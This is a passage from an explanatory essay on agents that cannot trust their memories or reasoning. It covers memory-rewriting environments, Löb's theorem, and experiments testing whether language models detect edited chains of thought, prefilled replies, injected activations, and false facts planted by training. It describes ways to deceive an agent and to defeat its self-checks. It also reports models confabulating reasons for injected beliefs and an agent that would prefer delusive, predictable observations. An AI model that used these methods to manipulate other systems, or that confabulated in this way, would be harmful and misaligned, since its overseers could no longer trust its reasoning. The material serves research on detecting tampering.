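If m is 1, this is 0.5, and if m is 0.1, it is about 0.91. She can keep her certainty only if m is zero. Ordinary updating can't produce any of the lower figures, because Bayes' rule never lowers a credence of 1.

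*I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, a talk on this case, is about whether people should fit their beliefs only to the evidence they have now or also to evidence they had earlier. If earlier evidence counts, what the traveller saw on the path still supports her certainty that she went by the mountains. But she can't tell whether she ever had that evidence, since a traveller who came by sea would be just as ready to claim it. The post *person moments make sense of anthropics* instead treats a past self's beliefs as one more source of information. On this view, forced memory loss changes how reliable that source is, and the agent should update on that source as it would on any other.

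The second approach suits a computer, which has to read its past conclusions from a disk. But under this approach, an outsider can make a record worthless without touching it. Suppose the dam system's log contains an entry that inspectors found no cracks, and the system knows that the outsider would have written the same entry if they had found some. The entry is then no evidence about cracks, even though the inspectors found none and the outsider did nothing.

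### Agents whose memory the environment can rewrite

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Nelson hoped to restrain with simulations, has a perfect memory of everything it has done and observed. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring studied similar agents whose memories can be altered. After each action, the environment gives the agent an entire history of actions and observations, which becomes the agent's memory. The environment may have altered any part of this history. The agent has unlimited computing power and nobody can change its code, but at first it doesn't suspect that its memory could be false.

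A deterministic agent always acts the same way given the same history, so it can check its memory by recalculating what it would have done. If a dam system's record shows that it opened a spillway when its rules would have kept the spillway closed, the record is false.

Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can get around this check indefinitely. It lets the agent act normally, then deletes the most recent part of the history and changes the last observation that remains. Every action still in the record is one the agent would have taken, because the altered observation comes after all of them. The environment continues from there and later repeats the process. Someone who did this to the dam system could show it many versions of the same flood and learn how it responds to each, while the system remembered only one.

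A clock that the outsider can't alter would reveal the missing time. But the environment can instead replace the whole history with an invented one of the right length, if it can predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that this works against agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions, because in some environments their behaviour eventually becomes predictable. They think an agent that seeks knowledge could be deceived only a finite number of times, since no environment can keep predicting its experiments. Their proof is incomplete, because they would still have to show that the environment couldn't turn the agent's real history into a convincing false one by some simple transformation. The agent can't rely on encrypting its memory either, because some environments never let it write to its memory.

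Acting at random can help an agent that can't detect changes to its memory. In Orseau and Ring's example, the environment notes one of the agent's early actions. Whenever the agent repeats that action, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state and gives no reward. Any other action earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent has the same memory each time, so it repeats the action forever and earns nothing. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns an average of 0.5. Orseau and Ring describe the deterministic agent as arbitrarily worse than the random one, however intelligent it is.

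Tossing a coin gives the agent no evidence about whether its memory is true, and it makes checking harder because the agent can no longer recalculate exactly what it would have done. The paper leaves open how a random agent could check its history. In the dam system, randomness would be more useful for choosing which gauges an inspector should read by hand. An outsider who kept resetting the system could learn a fixed order of inspection, but not one set by dice he couldn't predict or control.

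Orseau and Ring also propose a way to calculate how probable a memory is for an agent that doesn't know how much time has passed. For an agent that only observes, in environments that involve no chance, the probability of having memory m is:

P(m) = the sum, over all environments q, of w(q) × s(q, m)

Here w(q) is the prior probability of environment q, and s(q, m) is the weighted share of steps at which q gives the agent memory m. Earlier steps have to count for more than later ones because the weights of infinitely many steps must add up to a finite total. If the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an environment that gives the agent m at only the first and third steps has a share of 5/8.

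This is the probability that the memory would arise, which is different from the probability that it is genuine. To find the latter, the agent has to compare how much of the total comes from environments in which the memory is true. Suppose the dam system gives a 0.9 probability to an honest archive that would produce its present memory with probability 0.001. It gives the remaining 0.1 to a forger who would produce that memory with probability 0.01. Then:

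P(genuine, given the memory) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.47

The system began by trusting its archive, but the memory is just what the forger would want it to have.

The calculation becomes harder once the agent's own actions affect what happens. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do later, when it may not remember the present. That later choice depends on what it will then infer about its forgotten past, which leads to an infinite regress. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, but they suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

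The agent may also do the tampering itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that values accurate predictions would replace its observations with predictable ones if it could. A dam system built that way might prefer a stuck gauge to a working one because the stuck gauge's readings are easier to predict.

### Why an agent can't prove that its proofs are sound

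A consistent system that reasons by proof and can do enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. So if the dam system has stored a conclusion but deleted the proof, it cannot use a general proof of its own reliability to justify relying on the conclusion without repeating the work.

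Let □P mean "the system proves P". Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □P → P, which means "if I prove P, then P is true", it also proves P itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. A standard technique produces a sentence L that is equivalent to "if the system proves L, then P".
2. If the system proves L, it can also prove that it has done so. From these two results it can prove P. The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □P.
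3. We assumed that it proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can verify that it has proved L, which gives it □L. By step 3, it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system could prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for every P, it would prove every P. It would prove that its flood simulation outputs "holds" and also that the simulation doesn't. A consistent system can't do this. It can trust its own proofs in this sense only where it can already prove P. When P is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

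This doesn't make any particular proof doubtful. The dam system can recheck a proof if it has kept the steps. A system with stronger axioms can also prove that a weaker one is sound, but it can't prove its own soundness. If later versions of the dam system have stronger axioms, they may be able to confirm its past conclusions, but the present version can't prove that everything they prove will be true.

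The theorem applies even to a system that nobody has tampered with. A system's proof of its own soundness would also be little protection against tampering, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is sound. If an outsider added contradictory axioms, the system could therefore prove its own soundness.

### The self-trust of logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) obtained a weaker kind of self-trust by using probabilities instead of proofs. Their algorithm assigns credences to mathematical claims that it hasn't yet proved or refuted, such as what a long program will output. Each day, a separate process supplies more theorems, and the algorithm revises its credences.

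They treat each credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The algorithm has to set its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that meets this standard has, roughly, the following property:

P_today(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least about p

The algorithm's present credence in A, conditional on its later credence in A being above p, is at least about p. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares for too little and selling them later at the higher price, much as someone could exploit an agent that violated van Fraassen's principle.

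This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm never proves that all its later beliefs will be true. The property requires the supplied theorems to come from a consistent theory, so it isn't guaranteed if someone has inserted a contradiction. It also requires efficient procedures to generate the series of claims, the thresholds and the later dates. The exact theorem blurs the threshold p slightly to avoid problems with claims such as "my later credence in this claim will be below p".

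The theorem guarantees only that the amount by which the present credence falls short will shrink toward zero over an infinite series of claims. It gives no date by which the shortfall will be small, so it doesn't guarantee that the dam system's forecast for tonight is reliable.

The most important limitation for tampering is that the theorem covers only the algorithm's later outputs when it runs as specified. If someone edits the code, the number on the screen may not be covered by the theorem, which then gives the system no reason to trust that number, although it still holds for the original algorithm. Briggs's result has the same limitation, because its conditions require true evidence and correct updating. Before relying on either result, an agent has to estimate how likely it is that nobody will interfere.

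### What to arrange before the tampering

An agent that expects interference can decide in advance how to treat its later forecasts. The table shows the average squared error of three plans that the dam system could make at noon, where t is the probability that the outsider will force "holds" in the evening.

| Plan made at noon | t = 0.4 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the evening forecast as it stands | 0.21 | 0.37 |
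| Keep the noon forecast of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correct an evening forecast of 0.95 and accept one of 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The correction replaces 0.95 with 0.69 when t is 0.4, and with 0.55 when t is 0.8. It does best in both cases because it uses whatever information the evening forecast still contains. Keeping the noon forecast is better than accepting the evening one only if t is above 0.5. But the correction depends on the noon estimates of t and of what the outsider wants. If he wants to force "fails" instead, following the plan means accepting his false forecasts and discounting the honest ones.

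The operators should also keep the plan where he can't edit it, and have someone he can't influence carry it out. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and put wax in their ears, so that he couldn't steer toward the sirens and nobody could talk the crew into untying him. But the crew would also have missed a genuine warning. Under a rule that freezes the noon forecast, the operators would likewise ignore a crack that appeared at five o'clock. Such a commitment makes sense only if the agent's earlier judgement is likely to be better than its later judgement, even without the news that arrives in between.

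Records held by other people can preserve what the agent knew. If the traveller posts a letter from the mountain path to a friend, she can ask for it back when she reaches Shangri-La. Suppose that, had she come by sea, the guardians would have had a 1% chance of forging such a letter. A letter describing the mountains then restores her credence that she came through them to about 0.99. But if the guardians control the friend or the post, the letter is no better evidence than her memory. Orseau and Ring's objection to encryption also applies, since an agent can use an outside record only if its message gets out and the reply gets back unaltered.

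The dam system could send the second team its readings along with its forecast, so that the team could repeat the calculation. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, and later check whether the stored file still produces the same code. This check works only if nobody can construct a different file with the same code, and if the published copy and the checking program are intact. If the file has changed, the hash can't be used to restore the original.

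All these precautions can also protect an estimate that someone has already corrupted. If the outsider changed the system's prior at eleven o'clock, a copy made at noon preserves the altered figure, and people told to ignore the system's later objections will enforce it. Engineers therefore need dated copies from before the outsider gained access, and a way to find out when that was.

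## Whether language models notice tampering with their own reasoning

If the dam system could detect tampering as it happened, engineers would know which of its earlier estimates to restore. Researchers have begun to test this ability in language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with the right access can edit this text, called a chain of thought.

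Suppose the dam system is a language model, and an outsider changes one step in its chain of thought from "seepage is rising" to "seepage is steady". To disregard the resulting forecast for the right reason, the system has to notice that someone changed its reasoning, find the changed step, and recover the answer it would otherwise have reached.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. It may recover the right forecast without noticing the edit if it recalculates everything from the gauge readings. A system that notices the edit but can't locate it may have to discard the sound steps as well.

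### Edits to a written chain of thought

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested the open models GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large version of Qwen3. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a broader academic test and a mathematics competition. The researchers altered half of the models' chains of thought, gave each chain back to the model as its own, and checked whether the model could tell if anyone had changed it. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

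The six kinds of change were inserting an irrelevant step, deleting one step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing a longer passage, and replacing the chain of reasoning with another model's chain for the same question.

Without a warning that someone might have edited their chain of reasoning, the models detected changes no better than chance. With a warning they did modestly better, though many results were still statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the science and academic questions, most results were no better than chance even when half the chain was missing. The models did no better overall when they had to look for changes while still reasoning.

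Napa and colleagues then gave each model chains that other models had written. On the academic questions, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own chains than to another model's. The researchers conclude that the models spot abnormal reasoning in general and don't recognize their own. Some of the successes fit this explanation, because a person could have spotted the problem just by reading the chain. One model noticed that a chain went through the answer options from A to I but skipped H. Another noticed that a calculation gave −1 but the final answer was an option with 1.

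The researchers told the models that someone had altered one step, and how, then asked them to find it. On the academic questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They found paraphrased or deleted steps in only a low single-digit percentage of cases.

The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest. In a separate detection test, the researchers replaced it with a sentence that was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning. Accuracy fell well below 50%, so the models did worse than if they had always answered "no".

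This last result is the most worrying, because someone who wanted to falsify a dam forecast would write about seepage, not rainforests. But most of the changes were not designed to produce a wrong answer. A paraphrase, for example, keeps the meaning of a step, so missing it does little harm. Napa and colleagues cite informal tests from 2025 by Bartosz Cywiński and others, in which models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Napa's team expects the leading commercial models to be better at noticing edits, but couldn't test them because the companies don't let outsiders insert text into the chain of thought.

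### Returning to one's own answer

Some commercial models let users write the beginning of a visible reply and have the model continue it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this feature to test whether models recognize text that someone else has inserted into their replies. They asked about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, because a model that denies writing a harmful statement may only be objecting to its content. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other choice, let the model finish the reply, and asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

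Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recognized between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were. It never claimed that someone had inserted text when nobody had. The researchers also recorded whether the model's final position moved away from the one in the inserted text. The results for inserted passages of reasoning were roughly as follows.

| Claude Opus 4.5's final position | Recognized the insertion when asked | Did not recognize it |
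|---|---|---|
| Moved away from the inserted position | 24% | 25% |
| Went along with it | 11% | 40% |

About half of the time that the model resisted the inserted argument, it didn't recognize that someone else had written it. When the researchers instead wrote the first words of the answer itself, the model went along with them and then identified them as foreign in 28% of cases. Since the researchers asked about authorship last, the model may not have noticed anything while it was answering.

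Recognition and resistance also depended on different cues. Anthropic's models recognized inserted reasoning more often when another model had rephrased it in a different style, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference. A model that prefers indie games may resist an insertion by returning to its usual answer. The dam system has no usual answer for a flood it has never seen, so it would have to recalculate the forecast from the readings.

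Stronger prompting made models considerably better at noticing inserted reasoning. In the most favourable conditions Wang and colleagues measured, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 95% of it. But warning models before they answered also made them suspicious of unaltered text.

False alarms were a bigger problem in long programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to classify work as their own if it had succeeded, whether or not they had done it. Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added.

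The researchers also replaced single replies in ordinary conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at telling the replaced replies from the originals. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

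### Changes inside the network

An outsider with access to a model's internals can tamper with its reasoning without editing any text, by changing its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations associated with a concept such as "dust", then added them to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. It also had to name the concept correctly.

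Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept. Adding concepts didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so its reports didn't come just from a general tendency to agree. In one failed trial, Lindsey added "ocean", and the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then mentioned that the ocean was calm.

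Lindsey had explained the set-up to the models. When he instead asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the added concept.

Suppose the dam system detects tampering with its internals at the same rate, 20%, and starts with a 0.4 probability that someone has tampered. If it never gives false alarms and reports nothing, the probability falls only slightly:

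P(tampering, given no report) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.35

A report would be much stronger evidence. A hundred trials without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but even at that rate, a report would raise the probability of tampering to 0.82. Engineers should therefore take a report seriously but not be reassured when the model doesn't make one.

Experiments on open models have produced similar results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes tests of a Qwen model and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for one and 50 for the other), but they often detected that a concept had been added and then named the wrong one. Detection also varies with the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), 258 of 500 concepts had a detection rate below 32%. An outsider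 who knew which concepts were hard to detect could add one of those.

A model may also fail to report a change that is detectable in its internal activity. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had added a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the addition. These signs grew weaker in the last layers before the output. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Engineers who want to know whether someone has altered the dam system may therefore learn more from its internal activity than from its answers.

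In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to say a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Models usually called the word an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it invented a reason for saying it. Adding the concept after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare its words with a trace of what it was about to say. Someone who can alter both the words and the trace can defeat this check, just as an environment that rewrites an agent's whole history can defeat a check on its past actions.

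### A false belief about the request

In Lindsey's main experiment, the added concept had nothing to do with the conversation. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed models' internal states, but not the text of the prompt, so that the models were mistaken about what the user had asked for. For example, the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone, but the model responded as if the request were for one about a quark.

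Ou tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on eight pairs of topics. When the models had to quote the request, they gave the false topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four models wrote haikus clear enough to score, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the false topic.

Ou then added different warnings to the prompt. The table shows what those four models wrote about. The remaining answers were off-task or contained no haiku.

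| Warning in the prompt | Only the false topic | Both topics | Only the true topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| States the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% |

In the one model whose reasoning Ou analysed for this, 29% of the chains of thought that followed a warning attributed the conflict to the user having made a mistake or changed their mind. The rate was 8% after the vague warning and 46% after the warning that stated the true topic. In one case the model correctly inferred that the user had probably wanted a haiku about blockchain, but still wrote about mitochondria. Ou compares this to choice blindness, in which people confidently explain a choice they didn't make.

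When Ou put the false topic into the prompt as ordinary text, the same kind of warning did correct the models. The models could therefore overrule a false statement they had read, but rarely one that had become part of how they understood the task.

In a few other examples, Ou changed the model's beliefs about the language or format the user wanted. Asking "Are you sure?" in the next message didn't help. Stating the actual request got the right kind of answer, but the model treated the correction as a change of mind by the user and never noticed the tampering.

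Ou suggests that Lindsey's models did so much better than these because they could notice that a stray concept didn't fit the request. If the request itself seems different, the model has nothing intact to compare it with. This is plausible, but Ou and Lindsey also tested different models, and nobody knows whether Lindsey's Claude models would notice Ou's change.

The evidence is still limited because it comes from one author, small open models and mainly one simple task. The 96 haikus for each warning came from only 32 combinations of model and topic, and repeated attempts gave nearly identical results, so the true recovery rate could be as high as 8%. A model writing a haiku can also check the topic only by rereading the request, whereas a dam forecaster could compare a false belief with new readings.

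### False facts learned in training

An outsider could also plant a belief by training a model on false documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with a Llama model and 24 false claims. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, presenting it as true. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers compared this method with stating the claim in the prompt and with directly editing the parts of the network that store the fact.

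The trained models used most of the false claims in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. Telling the models that they had just learned something false in training and should answer from common sense and first principles reduced their acceptance of the claims only slightly. They also mostly held on to the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. When the claims came only from the prompt, models often gave them up under the same pressure.

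Planted claims were much weaker when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Scrutiny therefore seems to work best when the model still has a lot of knowledge that conflicts with the planted claim. A false belief about what rate of seepage is safe for a certain kind of dam would conflict with much less of what the model knows.

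It is unclear whether the trained models should have given up their beliefs. A calibrated agent that trusted the warning would have lost much of its confidence, because the warning came just before a question about the planted claim. But anyone can write a false warning in a prompt, just as an outsider can plant a false entry in the dam system's log.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small Qwen model to treat claims in its prompt as its own knowledge. In the paper, believing a claim means only behaving as if it were true. The training documents covered up to 10,000 false claims, and the relevant claim was in the prompt each time. Before training, when the model went along with a false claim, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. In tests on simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that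 relied on the false claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after.

The original model could have discounted the claims because it kept track of where they came from. The trained model often presented them as established facts, and critics of the refusal policy expected manipulated beliefs to look that way to an agent. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model's internal activity when it processed a false claim, but hardly at all in the trained model's. Even so, the trained model gave up its claims under repeated challenge more often than models that had learned a single claim from thousands of documents.

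In a later stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes its behaviour less reliable evidence of what it believes, because they had trained it to do well on almost the same measure. They also found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, which might help engineers detect such training even when the model can't.

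### Suspicion of other people

People and language models are better at discounting a claim when they know who made it and why. Kerem Oktar and colleagues studied this in people in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In their mathematical model, an adviser chooses what to recommend partly for the listener's benefit and partly for his own:

Adviser's reward = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × adviser's own benefit

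Here λ measures the adviser's goodwill, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. A rational listener considers why the adviser might have made the recommendation. If a selfish adviser would earn $1,000 by recommending a credit card, he would probably recommend it whether or not it was good, so his advice is weak evidence of the card's quality, just as a dam forecast is weak evidence if someone may have forced it.

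In the first experiment, 626 people judged advice about credit cards, houses and medicines. The credit card recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn between nothing and $1,000 if the listener signed up. People's average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. However, the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the same data, and averages hide differences between individuals. Incentives increased trust when the adviser and the listener shared the payoff, which a simple rule of distrusting anyone with an incentive would not have predicted.

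Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models similar scenarios. Judgements from models without special training in step-by-step reasoning correlated with people's at above 0.9, compared with 0.64 to 0.87 for reasoning models. The models did far worse on 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, where their judgements of product quality correlated below 0.2 with the rational model. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results considerably.

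In another of their experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a number and could revise it after seeing another player's figure. Like people, both models moved less toward the figure when the player had offered it as advice than when the models had secretly observed it. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved further toward the other player's figure in both cases.

In the credit card scenarios, the model can read in the prompt who is giving the advice and what that person stands to gain. It has no such information about an edit to its chain of thought, because the edit looks like its own work. Engineers could partly make up for this by recording who or what wrote each step of the dam system's reasoning, and storing that record where the outsider can't reach it.

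### What the philosophical cases take for granted

Philosophers ask what the pilot at high altitude should believe when she can read her altimeter and understand what it implies about her reasoning. Ou's models also received a warning, in plain text, but some of them used the false belief to explain the warning away. Independence forbids this kind of reasoning, which resembles the drugged volunteer's argument that he must be immune because his answer is right.

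A principle about how an agent should reason can be correct even if many agents violate it, so these failures don't count against Independence, but they do make it harder to apply. Engineers can't assume the dam system will disregard suspect reasoning just because they have pointed it out. They may have to remove that reasoning themselves and have the system start again from the readings.

Egan and Elga's limits on how unreliable an agent can think it is apply only if the agent knows its own credences. But the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested gave answers about its own state that conflicted with its internal activity, so the dam system may also be unable to report its credences accurately.

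The dispute between the steadfast view and Independence remains open. Most of the tests on altered reasoning recorded whether a model reported a change or which answer it gave, not whether its confidence in an answer moved by the right amount. Researchers could test that by altering a known share of a model's forecasts, telling it the share, and checking whether its confidence fell from 0.95 to the figure that Bayes' rule gives. This would show whether the model follows the rule, but not whether a forecaster that had in fact reasoned correctly ought to follow it.

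Nor do these experiments test the simulation argument, which doesn't depend on anyone editing the agent's reasoning.
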